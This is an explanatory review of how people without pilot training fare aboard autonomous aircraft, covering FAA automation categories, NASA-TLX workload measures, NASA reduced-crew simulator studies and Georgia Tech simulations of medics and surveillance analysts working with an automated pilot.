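# People without pilot training aboard autonomous aircraft: safety, workload and who is in the loop

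## Aircraft that fly themselves and the people aboard who cannot

In an autonomous aircraft, software controls the flight path without a pilot at the controls. Researchers call this software an AI pilot, or sometimes an automated pilot. Many autonomous aircraft are drones with nobody aboard, but developers are also building larger ones to carry people, including eVTOLs (electric aircraft that take off and land vertically). Some of the people aboard will have no pilot training, such as a passenger in an air taxi, a medic with a patient, or an analyst watching a sensor display. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* that most research on people and self-driving vehicles has paired autonomous cars with licensed drivers or autonomous aircraft with professional pilots. They found little research on people who cannot operate the vehicle but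 have an important job to do aboard.

Agbeyibor's *Human AI Collaboration* describes one such job in a simulated flight at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A medic rides in the cabin with an infant born at 29 weeks, who needs an incubator and must reach a hospital for heart surgery at rush hour. The AI pilot flies the aircraft, and the medic interacts with it through a touchscreen while also logging the infant's vital signs on a screen. The sky is overcast, and in one version of the scenario the landing zone contains an unmarked obstacle.

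### Who does which part of the flying

Student pilots learn three priorities, in order: aviate, navigate, communicate. *Fly the Aircraft First* (2015), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that aviating means controlling the aircraft's attitude, airspeed and altitude; navigating means working out where the aircraft is and where it is going; and communicating means talking to air traffic control or others outside. Its cautionary example is Eastern Airlines Flight 401, in December 1972. Four professional aviators in the cockpit became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light and nobody was flying the airplane. Of the 176 people aboard, 101 died. Software does not get distracted in this way, which is a large part of the case for having it control the aircraft.

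On the medic's flight, someone or something also has to handle failures, and someone has to decide whether to continue. Agbeyibor assumes an AI pilot that competently handles normal conditions and basic departures from them, while the people aboard contribute their knowledge of the mission and the situation. If the aircraft's sensors detect the obstacle, avoiding it is a matter of control and navigation. If they miss it, the medic may be the only one who can notice it, and the medic may be looking at the infant. The decision to hold, land elsewhere or turn back depends partly on fuel and weather, for which the software has data. It also depends on how long the infant can wait, which is a medical judgment.

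This is why the FAA objects to the phrase "autonomous aircraft". In its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) it insists that designers automate specific tasks, and it sorts automated tasks into four categories by what remains for the pilot:

- *Assistive* automation helps a pilot who performs the task.
- *Supervised* automation performs the task while a pilot monitors it, ready to correct it or take over.
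- *Alternative* automation needs no monitoring while it runs, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot performs the task in the rest.
- *Autonomous* automation performs the task with no supervision and no means for the pilot to do it instead, so it has to handle every possible operating condition.

Supervised and alternative automation both need a person who can take the task back. A medic cannot take over flying the aircraft, so either someone on the ground must be able to do so over a data link, or aircraft control must meet the FAA's strict definition of autonomous, which is very demanding.

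Engineers have already built automation that needs no human backup for narrow tasks. The US Department of Transportation's *Simplified Vehicle Operations* (2024) gives the example of digital engine control, which manages the fuel mixture at all times and has no manual backup. The report's title refers to designing controls, displays and automation so that the operator needs less skill and training. The department wants such automation to be "fail-functional", meaning that it keeps working after a fault and nobody needs training as its backup. Dealing with a blocked landing site is much harder to automate than managing a fuel mixture, though. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, an industry body, has divided a pilot's work into 13 skill categories. Head's *Stick and rudder not required* (2020) reported that automation was already demonstrably better at aircraft handling and navigation,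 while people still had an edge in decision making.

### The people who may be involved

A *non-pilot crew member* has a job aboard, such as nursing or running sensors, but is not trained to fly. A *passenger* has no job aboard. A *safety pilot* is a qualified pilot who rides along during a test, ready to take control. A *remote pilot* flies an aircraft from the ground over a data link, and a *ground supervisor* oversees one or more aircraft that fly themselves. The table gives typical arrangements, but designs differ, especially in which commands a passenger or supervisor can give.

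| Person | Can see | Can decide | Can physically do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-pilot crew member | The patient or sensor display, the view outside, the AI pilot's screen | Mission matters; sometimes a waypoint or destination | Do the mission job and enter requests; cannot fly by hand |
| Passenger | The cabin, the view outside, any passenger display | Little beyond asking for help or a landing | Follow instructions and use any call button |
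| Safety pilot | Flight instruments and the view outside | When to take over or end the test | Fly the aircraft |
| Remote pilot | Instrument data and any camera images sent to the ground | The conduct of the flight | Fly the aircraft while the link works |
| Ground supervisor | Data from one or several aircraft | Whether to reroute, hold or land | Send commands that the AI pilot carries out, while the link works |

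Remote operators miss some of the cues that a pilot on board notices without effort. A drone specialist quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *The unseen hand* notes that they cannot hear the rush of wind that indicates a dive. A medic in the cabin can hear it but may not know what it means.

Having a safety pilot aboard changes what a test can prove, even if the pilot never touches the controls, because the pilot could correct the medic's mistakes and an ordinary flight would not have that safeguard.

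Under US rules, one *pilot in command* is directly responsible for a flight and has final authority over it, whether or not that person is moving the controls.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the system needs them to act or approve before it goes ahead. A person *on the loop* watches and may intervene. A person *out of the loop* lacks the awareness or the means to intervene.

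The FAA's air taxi pages use different terms, referring to "remotely piloted and remotely supervised autonomous aircraft". Roughly, a remote pilot is in the loop and a remote supervisor is on the loop. These terms describe the roles of people on the ground but don't specify what anyone in the cabin can do. Companies have not settled their vocabulary either. Dan Dalton, a vice president at the Californian air taxi developer Wisk Aero, told Aerospace America that "we kind of go back and forth" between calling its flights autonomous and calling them monitored. Either way, he said, the aircraft will make many decisions itself under the supervision of a human on the ground.

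These terms only make sense task by task. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, describes a second Georgia Tech simulation, in which an intelligence analyst is aboard an aircraft that searches a stretch of coast for armed ships. The AI pilot flies the aircraft, navigates and communicates. The researchers left classifying the ships entirely to the analyst, who can also replace the next point on the route at any time. So the analyst is in the loop for the mission, on the loop for the route, and out of the loop for manual control of the aircraft.

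The analyst can also drop out of the loop on the route. One version of the AI pilot steers around the weapons range of enemy ships without being asked. In a few runs, its calculation found no safe solution and the software gave no warning, so the aircraft flew into weapons range unless the analyst rerouted it. The analysts could intervene throughout, but some did not realize that they needed to. Better alerts would help them, but not a medic who spots the obstacle on the landing zone and has no touchscreen command to stop the descent.

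### Measuring awareness and workload

*Situation awareness* is the technical name for what those analysts lacked. It has three parts: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. The medic needs all three, which means seeing the object on the ground, understanding that it lies inside the landing zone, and realizing that the aircraft is about to descend onto it.

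Agbeyibor and colleagues measured participants' awareness with questions after each simulated flight. For instance, they asked how many purple targets had appeared, accepting answers within one of the correct number, and which quarter of the search area held the fewest ships. This method takes little effort and does not interrupt the flight, but it has two weaknesses. It relies on memory, so an analyst who knew something during the flight and then forgot it scores as unaware. The example questions also differ between versions of the AI pilot, so a lower pass rate could mean that the question was harder. The researchers also used eye tracking, which shows whether participants looked at the display but not whether they understood it.

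*Workload* is the demand that a task makes on a person. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire which, according to NASA, Sandra Hart developed at the agency's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People fill it in during a task or immediately afterwards. As Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, recalls, its original application was aviation and its original focus was crew complement, the number of people a cockpit needs. Its six scales are:

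- *mental demand*: how much thinking and deciding the task took
- *physical demand*: how much bodily work
- *temporal demand*: how much time pressure
- *performance*: how well people think they did
- *effort*: how hard they had to work to do it
- *frustration*: how irritated or discouraged they felt

The first three subscales describe the demands the task places on the person, and the other three describe how the person interacted with the task. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) takes this division from the scale's developers.

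In the original procedure a person rates each scale from 0 to 100. Performance runs from good at 0 to poor at 100, so that a high number always means a heavier load. The person also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight. With ratings *r* and weights *w*, the overall score is

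$$W=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

If a medic rates the six scales, in the order above, at 70, 20, 80, 40, 60 and 30, and the weights are 4, 1, 5, 2, 2 and 1, the weighted score is 62 and the plain average is 50. Some researchers skip the weights and use the plain average, known as raw TLX. Agbeyibor did this in the medic simulation, with ratings on a seven-point scale. Scores from different studies are therefore often not comparable, and comparing conditions within one study is safer.

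A low score also does not show that a flight was safe. An analyst who has not noticed that the aircraft is heading into weapons range may feel relaxed. The total score combines work on the patient with work on the aircraft. The FAA warns that automation may reduce workload in normal operation and increase it in demanding situations, including failures. A single rating for a whole flight can therefore hide the few minutes when workload was high.

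### Fixed rules and machine learning

Much of what is called an "AI pilot" is conventional automation rather than a system that has learned to fly. The surveillance aircraft avoids armed ships with A*, a standard algorithm for finding a path across a map, and with control barrier functions, mathematical functions that keep the aircraft inside a set of safe states. Neither involves learning from data. A machine-learning system learns its behavior from examples or by trial and error, and its designers may be unable to list in advance what it will do.

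Fixed rules matter to someone who cannot fly because an instructor can tell a medic what the aircraft will do if it loses its data link, and the medic can recognize a departure from that. A military test pilot writing in War on the Rocks describes losing this check when supervising newer autonomous systems, whose behavior can be "both correct and unexpected". If a test pilot cannot assume that unexpected behavior is a malfunction, a medic is unlikely to know when it is one.

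Software that follows fixed rules can still be unsafe. Head recounts how software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 repeatedly pushed their noses down because it acted on one failed sensor, and 346 people died. Designers can also combine the two approaches. In one proposal Head describes, an aircraft whose computer vision fails can no longer check an unprepared landing area, so it would switch to a simpler backup system and fly to a known helipad or runway, without suddenly requiring anyone aboard to act. That would suit the medic's flight fairly well if the system detects its own failure and the infant can tolerate the detour.

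The FAA classifies AI-based systems as automation and asks designers to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant", because personifying a machine can mislead people about its capabilities. The same objection applies to "AI pilot". Two participants in the surveillance experiment, both unfamiliar with AI, attributed the aircraft's behavior to deliberate intentions.

### The kinds of evidence

Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, argue that the safety of such new divisions of work calls for a body of relevant, reproducible research. The existing evidence is incomplete. Studies of trained pilots show how people and automation fail together, but they don't cover people who cannot fly. Simulator experiments do include non-pilots, though in small numbers and without real danger; Doda, Feigh and colleagues (2025),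 in *Human-AI Interaction in Autonomous Medical Evacuation Helicopters*, tested 22 people with medical qualifications. A mathematical safety guarantee can cover every path a modeled aircraft might take, but it holds only while the real aircraft and its surroundings match the model. Demonstration flights use real aircraft in real weather, but the organizers choose the day and the route and may put a safety pilot aboard. Aircraft already in service build up experience that no experiment can match, though a good record in a small aircraft over open country is weak evidence of how safe an air ambulance would be in a city. The rules on command determine who is responsible for a flight, but that person may have no practical way of changing its course.

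## What trained pilots contribute when something goes wrong

NASA and the FAA studied what pilots contribute by removing one from the crew in a flight simulator and seeing what got worse. Randall Bailey and colleagues reported the results in 2017. The study always kept at least one pilot, so it didn't test the medic's situation, but it gives a baseline for it by showing how much work a failure creates and how well a qualified pilot copes.

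### The NASA crew-size study

*Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) describes a simulator study in which 18 pairs of airline pilots, all current on the Boeing 737-800, flew that aircraft from Denver to Albuquerque. They had an air traffic controller on the radio and only the conventional automation already in airliners. On some flights, both pilots worked throughout. On others, which NASA called reduced-crew flights, one pilot rested behind a device that blocked out sight and sound, and could return only after a two-minute delay. On the rest, one pilot flew alone.

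The researchers introduced six failures, including unreliable airspeed readings, a fuel leak and a rudder trim that ran away to one side. Two of the six disabled the autopilot for the rest of the flight.

*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) reports how crews responded when airspeed readings went wrong. A warning light came on before the more obvious alarms, and 67% of two-pilot crews noticed it in time, compared with 56% of reduced crews and 33% of lone pilots.

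In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues found that two-pilot crews started the right checklist an average of 0.9 minutes after a hydraulic leak, while lone pilots took about three times as long. The leak had disconnected the autopilot, so a lone pilot had to fly by hand while looking through the handbook. Two of the six lone pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One selected the wrong autopilot mode and lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. The other worked on checklists for almost ten minutes while the aircraft descended 12,000 feet with no autopilot engaged and nobody actively flying it.

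Even two-pilot crews had trouble with diagnosis. In another run, a generator's drive shaft broke and set off various warning lights. Pilots urgently needed to disconnect the drive before it damaged the generator further or started a fire. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues report in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure* that half of the two-pilot crews chose the right checklist first, compared with 17% of reduced crews and 17% of lone pilots. A third of the two-pilot crews never ran that checklist.

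The loss of both generators was the hardest of the failures that NASA described in detail. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues analyze it in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*. The table gives mean ratings by the pilot flying. Workload is rated on the NASA-TLX from 0 to 100, and safety from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). "Other crews" covers the separate averages for two-pilot and reduced crews.

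| Failure | Workload, lone pilot | Workload, other crews | Safety, lone pilot | Safety, other crews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydraulic leak | 53 | 29 and 35 | 4.3 | 1.3 and 2.3 |
| Broken drive shaft | 67 | 42 and 47 | 4.5 | 1.75 and 3.3 |
| Both generators lost | 74 | 64 and 65 | 4.8 | 2.5 and 3.0 |

With only six pilots or crews in each group, the workload differences were not statistically significant for any single failure, but lone pilots reported significantly more work across all the failures combined. The gap was smallest for the worst failure, probably because it overloaded everyone. The safety ratings deserve less weight than the timings and errors because airline pilots have a professional interest in the answer. They rated flying alone as unacceptable even when nothing went wrong.

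The NASA report's statement that every crew completed a safe landing, which Werfelman quotes, is generous. After the generator failure, one pilot flying alone never extended the flaps, touched down at 200 knots, above the tires' design speed, and ran off the side of the runway before steering back onto it. A reduced crew also left the runway.

The trend from two pilots to one can't simply be extended to none, because much of the lone pilot's trouble came from having to fly, read and talk on the radio at once in a cockpit built for two. An aircraft designed to fly itself need not give anyone all three jobs at once. But failures would still happen, and something would have to handle them.

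### Rescues and errors

Simulators test failures that somebody anticipated. To see how pilots handle unanticipated ones, Sarter and colleagues examined 14 airline accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. On United Airlines Flight 232, an engine broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the crew steered with engine thrust. They had no procedure to follow because the manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered such a failure so unlikely that nobody had written one. On Qantas Flight 72, the flight control software wrongly acted on faulty sensor data and twice pitched the nose down. The captain recovered and took manual control. In half of the 14 accidents, the two pilots needed help from others who happened to be aboard.

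The researchers chose these accidents because the pilots did well, so the set can't show how often pilots do well. They also describe TransAsia Airways Flight 235, whose crew lost one engine just after takeoff and then shut down the working one. Of the 58 people aboard, 43 died. A medic without engine controls could not have made that mistake, but could not have saved Flight 232 either. Etherington and colleagues note that crew error is cited in over 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft, while hardly any data exist on how many accidents crews prevent. Nobody can therefore calculate the net effect of removing pilots.

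### Why supervising automation is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic argument against relying on a person to supervise automation. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew on other people's experiments and wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

"Ironies of Automation" starts from the observation that designers automate what they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, including taking over in an emergency. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice, and more of it than usual because something has already gone wrong. The person must also understand the current state of the system, which takes time. Plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing.

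Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happened there. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails. If designers installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, a person can't check its decisions as it makes them and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

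In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reproduces specialist decisions from stored rules, and then made the program fail. People with low situation awareness tended to decide more slowly after the failure. How much control people had kept made a large difference to their awareness, and the researchers concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving an answer. This suggests that leaving the person some of the work would help.

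The missed airspeed light is later evidence for the argument about watching. The later evidence on fading skill is weaker. After the generator failure, every crew's approach was unstable at some point below 1,000 feet, which is what Bainbridge would predict for people used to autopilots. But the researchers had no record of how recently each pilot had practiced flying by hand, and flying hours did not predict success. A recently hired first officer was among the best performers, and a very experienced captain was the worst.

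Pilots with good displays do not seem to need a long time to catch up on a flight they have not been following. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes a NASA experiment in which 35 airline pilots at a ground station helped an aircraft in trouble. Some had been following the flight beforehand, while others had not and received only a one-line message about it. The two groups performed equally well.

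### Whether the argument carries over to people who cannot fly

Some of the known problems with automation do not apply to a medic aboard an autonomous aircraft with no pilot. The medic has no flying skill to lose. Endsley and Kiris define the out-of-the-loop problem as a handicap in resuming manual operation, and nobody aboard this flight will do that. Leaving out the pilot even has an advantage. Bainbridge complained that designers leave the operator to handle whatever they could not automate. Without a pilot aboard, designers have to solve the problem or give it to someone on the ground.

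Other parts of the problem are worse for someone without pilot training. An out-of-practice pilot who takes over may be clumsy but still knows what the aircraft should be doing. Bainbridge considered whether an unskilled person can monitor automation and concluded that, in complex operations, the monitor must know what correct behavior looks like, which takes special training or displays. A medic with neither may not recognize a failure. For example, the medic may not know whether a steep descent is an emergency or a normal approach. Everyone's attention is limited, and the medic is also supposed to be watching the infant.

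Keeping people involved is also a less effective remedy when they have no pilot training. Controlling the route did not keep every surveillance analyst aware of it, and a medic learns nothing about hydraulics or electrical power by approving a route.

Bainbridge argued that having a plant operator call a supervisor for help does not solve the problem of lost practice, because the supervisor would be out of practice too. The same applies to a ground supervisor who rarely has to intervene, and who must also work through a data link. Workload also limits ground support. In another of the NASA experiments, when a captain asked for help, the person on the ground stopped working on other flights. Battiste and colleagues concluded that someone helping an aircraft in trouble should hand off all the others. One supervisor can therefore oversee many aircraft only if few of them fail at once and somebody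 is free to take the rest.

### One emergency in four steps

Handling a failure means noticing it, diagnosing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The loss of both generators is a good test because NASA recorded all four steps for trained pilots. Suppose a similar failure happens on the medic's flight, at night and in bad weather, with 30 minutes of emergency battery power.

All the airline crews noticed the failure, since the cockpit went dark and alarms sounded. The medic would probably notice the lights going out, but a failure like the hydraulic leak might give no sign in the cabin. The automation must therefore detect aircraft faults on its own, though the medic can report things that sensors may miss, such as smoke. Pilots in the study remarked that in a real aircraft they would have felt the loss of cabin pressure in their ears, and a medic could feel it too.

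No crew fully diagnosed the failure. The crews understood that the generators had failed, but up to eighteen secondary lights also came on, and the pilots had to work out which ones mattered. All but one crew lost cabin pressure, and no crew understood that the air-conditioning units had tripped off and needed resetting. If qualified pilots could not trace this fault, a medic could not either, so automation must take over the diagnosis of aircraft faults completely. The medic needs to know how long the aircraft can stay up and where it can land.

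A second person helped most with choosing where to land. All six lone pilots headed back to Denver without looking for better weather, although the cloud base there was only 500 feet. Three of the six two-pilot crews found Grand Junction, where the cloud base was 10,000 feet. One reduced crew chose Santa Fe and took 48 minutes to land, well beyond the guaranteed life of the battery. Software can compare every airport within reach almost at once. Battiste and colleagues describe a planning tool that ranks diversion airports and lets the user change the weight given to factors such as arrival time and available services. A medic could use a similar tool to prioritize a hospital with a heart surgeon over a smoother landing, provided that the tool excludes any site beyond the battery's range. But the medic may be busy resuscitating the infant, so the automation must be able to choose a site without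 the medic's input.

To act on the failure, the crews had to fly by hand for almost 30 minutes and then make an instrument approach without the usual guidance. Almost all of them landed about 20 knots too fast. The medic can do none of this, so automation must do all of it. But the electrical failure on the 737 disabled the autopilot, which a medic would depend on, so the flight computers need power that survives such a failure. The failure also disabled one of the radios, so the designer can't count on a remote pilot. Bainbridge's stricter rule is that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system.

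All this assumes that the AI pilot is working. On Qantas Flight 72, the flight software malfunctioned and the captain recovered by flying manually. An aircraft without a pilot needs a separate system that can detect such a fault and fly safely without using the faulty data.

### Who gets the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over the failure. She calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because they protect the technology by absorbing blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

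One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from a misleading reading. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

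This could happen to the medic. Suppose the touchscreen has a button to abandon the landing, but the medic is treating the infant and does not press it, and the aircraft hits the unmarked obstacle. An investigator could list the button as a missed chance to prevent the accident. Even if the law makes somebody else responsible for the flight, an employer or a newspaper could still blame the medic. Adding controls for reassurance could increase the risk of blame if the medic has neither the time nor the knowledge to use them.

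Elish's idea is open to reasonable objections. Operators sometimes do make things worse, and she accepts that they did at Three Mile Island. To call blame misplaced, one has to establish how much control the person had, and the concept offers no way to measure that. A medic who ignored a clear warning, with time to respond and a command that worked, would deserve some of the blame. Elish's evidence also comes from a few famous accidents and their press coverage, which can illustrate a pattern but can't show how common it is. Expert accounts of Three Mile Island did shift attention to the plant's design, though Elish replies that the popular story about the operators persisted.

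The public may also expect less of a nurse than of a pilot, and be slower to blame the nurse for a crash. If so, people are more likely to blame the ground supervisor, whose title implies more control than the job may give.

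## Simulator tests of surveillance crews with an AI pilot

The airline studies give only indirect evidence of how someone who has never flown would cope when an AI pilot fails. The Georgia Tech surveillance simulation tested this more directly, because most of its participants had never flown. Two papers by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues cover the simulation. *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance* analyzes four versions of the AI pilot. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews for Intelligence, Surveillance* looks more closely at two of them, including the one that sometimes failed without warning.

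### The job and the people who did it

The slides for a 2024 talk version of *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* describe the fictional story participants were told. In it, the military has lost the satellite links it uses to control its surveillance drones, so it is putting newly recruited intelligence analysts aboard autonomous aircraft instead. The analyst's job is to find armed enemy ships hiding among fishing and cargo vessels off San Diego. Participants sat in a mock-up of a small eVTOL, with scenery from Microsoft Flight Simulator outside the windows, and used a mouse to work on a 20-inch map display. A Navy pilot who flies patrol aircraft helped design the scenarios.

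*Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, describes the analyst's task. The analyst first moved the cursor over each ship to get its identification number. The aircraft then had to fly close enough for a long-range camera to show what type of ship it was, and closer still for a high-resolution camera to show whether it was a threat. Enemy ships appeared in red, with a ring marking the range of their weapons, and the aircraft took damage whenever it was inside a ring. The analyst was supposed to finish quickly and avoid damage, but these goals could conflict because the shortest route might run through a ring.

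Thirty people completed the study, and the researchers dropped three whose data were incomplete. Of the remaining 27, 22 had no flight experience, four had less than ten hours, and one was a licensed pilot with 130 hours. They came from the university and the surrounding area and were aged 19 to 35, with a mean age of 23. This sample is a reasonable stand-in for new military recruits, but a worse one for experienced nurses or air taxi passengers in their seventies.

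Each person flew eight trials, one with each version of the AI pilot at each of two task loads, and the researchers varied the order to even out the effects of practice and fatigue. At low load, there were 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and the aircraft flew a rectangular search pattern. At high load, there were 20 ships moving at 15 knots, and the aircraft swept back and forth across the area in a more complicated "ladder" pattern. Because the number of ships, their speed and the search pattern all changed together, the experiment can't show which of them made the job harder.

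### Four ways to share the route

| Version | What the AI pilot does | Who controls the route | Who keeps clear of armed ships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waypoint | Flies a set search pattern and always diverts to a point that the analyst clicks | Analyst | Analyst |
| Collaborative | Flies the pattern and accepts or refuses the analyst's points, without giving a reason | Both | Analyst |
| Collision Avoidance | Steers around weapons ranges, both on the pattern and on the way to the analyst's points | Analyst | Both |
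| Search Optimization | Proposes a better search pattern on request, which the analyst accepts or rejects | Analyst | Analyst |

Agbeyibor and colleagues number these versions from 0 to 3 as rising levels of autonomy, but the versions don't form a single scale. Collaborative takes some control away from the analyst, Collision Avoidance takes over handling a hazard, and Search Optimization gives advice. A difference between two versions could therefore have several causes, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiment's design limited how well they could compare the versions.

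### What more ships did to workload and awareness

Participants filled in the NASA-TLX after every trial, rating each scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how the ratings changed when the load went from low to high.

| Scale | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Mental demand | +9.9 |
| Physical demand | +1.7 |
| Temporal demand | +7.0 |
| Effort | +11.5 |
| Frustration | +13.1 |
| Performance (how well people thought they did) | −16.4 |

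All six changes were statistically significant, though the change in physical demand was tiny, as expected for a job done with a mouse. Missions also lasted longer at high load, and the aircraft took more damage. These results mainly confirm that the high-load trials were harder, which the researchers needed to establish before interpreting anything else. They had hoped heart rate variability would provide a measure of workload that didn't depend on people's opinions, but it showed no clear relationship with the load.

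Agbeyibor and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.37 between mental demand and mission length, with a p-value below 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.) They say they added up the ratings and times for each person, but a correlation of 0.37 among 27 totals would have a p-value of about 0.06. The reported p-value fits the 216 separate trials better. If they used those trials, we can learn little from the correlation, because the high-load trials were both longer and more demanding.

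To test situation awareness, the researchers asked one question after each trial and graded the answer pass or fail. The average pass rate was 0.79 at low load and 0.61 at high load, a significant difference (p = 0.009). Part of the drop is probably a real loss of awareness, since people with more ships to sort had less attention to spare. Memory may also have contributed, since a count of 20 ships is harder to remember to within one than a count of 10.

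### Refusals without a reason

The Collaborative version annoyed participants the most. An analyst would click on a point, see an alert that the AI pilot could not comply, and watch the aircraft continue its own pattern. Afterwards, participants mainly complained that they could not see the logic behind such decisions. They also clicked on more points with this version than with any other, perhaps because some were repeating requests, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

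The researchers concluded from this that an AI pilot that shares authority without explaining itself raises workload and lowers situation awareness, perceived performance and mission results. Their data support a rise in frustration, but not much else in that conclusion. Only frustration and performance, of the six NASA-TLX scales, differed significantly between versions, and people on average rated their own performance highest with Collaborative. That version also had the highest pass rate on the awareness questions at low load. The refusals frustrated people, but the experiment doesn't show that they made anyone less safe.

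The experiment also did not include an AI pilot that refused requests and gave its reasons, so it cannot separate dislike of being refused from dislike of not being told why. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Richard Agbeyibor*, from November 2025, summarizes a later surveillance experiment by the same team with multiple agents, in which giving people more information about the software's plans and reasoning improved both performance and teamwork. The full paper appeared in AIAA's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2026). An explanation would also have a practical use on the medic's flight, because a medic whose request to divert has just been refused needs to know whether the hospital is out of range or whether it is worth asking again in five minutes.

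Participants sometimes mistook normal flying for a fault. Several complained that the AI pilot did not turn immediately when they clicked on a new point. An aircraft needs room to turn, but the display drew a straight line to the new point, which gave people the wrong idea of what to expect. Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest drawing the curved path that the aircraft will fly. This would be a simple example of the kind of display Bainbridge asked for, one that shows an untrained person what correct behavior looks like.

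### What automatic avoidance bought, and what it cost

Participants clearly preferred Collision Avoidance. They liked controlling the route while the software dealt with the armed ships, and some said this freed them to plan further ahead. At low load, the aircraft took hardly any damage with either Waypoint or Collision Avoidance. At high load, damage rose with Waypoint but stayed very low on most flights with Collision Avoidance.

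The drawback was that missions took longer. *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) puts the increase in this first experiment at up to 20%. In the team's own follow-up, which used an updated simulator, 21 participants and stationary ships, the average mission lasted 229 seconds with Waypoint and 367 seconds with Collision Avoidance, an increase of 60%. That may be an acceptable delay for a patrol aircraft avoiding missiles, but an ambulance flight has less time to spare.

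To weigh damage against time, Agbeyibor and colleagues combined them into a single score:

$$\text{Score}=\frac{1}{2}\left(2-\frac{D}{D_{\max}}-\frac{T}{T_{\max}}\right)$$

Here *D* is the damage on a flight, *T* is its duration, and the two maximums are the highest values recorded for any participant. Higher scores are better. A flight with a tenth of the highest damage and half the longest time scores 0.7, as does a flight with no damage that takes 60% of the longest time.

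Collision Avoidance did better on this measure at high load, and its results were more consistent. The interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) was 0.163 with Waypoint and 0.057 with Collision Avoidance. The researchers take this to mean that automation can ensure a minimum standard even from the least skilled operator.

That conclusion is too strong. The interquartile range leaves out the worst quarter of flights, which are the ones that people aboard care about. The flight with the most damage also sets the maximum in the formula, so one terrible flight makes the damage on all the others look small. The researchers say that safety should come before speed when there are people aboard, but their score gives the two equal weight.

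### Failures without warning

The flights outside the interquartile range include the silent failures already mentioned, in which the aircraft flew into an enemy ship's ring without warning. These failures happened at high load with Collision Avoidance switched on, when the armed ships crowded the aircraft so that the software could not calculate a safe command.

The analyst could prevent the damage by clicking on a different point. This required no flying skill, but the analyst had to notice in time that the software was not avoiding the ring ahead. That was probably hard, because the software had avoided every earlier ring, and an approaching aircraft may look much the same whether or not it is about to turn away. The display showed a running damage score in the top left corner, but the score changed only when it was too late to prevent the damage.

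Some participants did not step in, and their aircraft took damage. Agbeyibor and colleagues say the failures happened in "a few instances", which may understate how common they were. Their chart of damage at high load shows five outliers caused by failed avoidance, nearly a fifth of the 27 flights. It omits another five points that were too extreme to plot. If those were failures of the same kind, the total is more than a third. The researchers don't say how many failures participants caught in time, so we can't calculate how often an untrained person rescues the aircraft.

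The researchers call these episodes over-reliance on the automation. That is partly fair, since the analysts shared responsibility for avoiding the ships and had a working command. But they got no warning when that responsibility became theirs alone. Calling this over-reliance blames the person, much as Elish describes, when the easier remedy is in the software. A program can detect that it has failed to find a safe command and sound an alarm.

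It is also unclear whether flying experience would have helped, because the experiment had no comparison group of trained pilots. In NASA's simulator, a third of the two-pilot airline crews failed to notice a lit warning light in time. A pilot might recognize a bad heading sooner than an analyst would, but one who trusted the software and was busy classifying ships might have flown into the ring too.

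In the follow-up, Jimenez Cortes and colleagues chose starting positions that kept the ships' rings from trapping the aircraft, which almost eliminated damage. The avoidance software still failed a few times, when a participant picked a new destination while the aircraft was at the edge of a ring and flying at full speed. The researchers expect operators to learn caution in such places with experience. Professional analysts may do so, but relying on this makes safety depend on the crew's training again, and a medic who flies twice a month would have little chance to learn.

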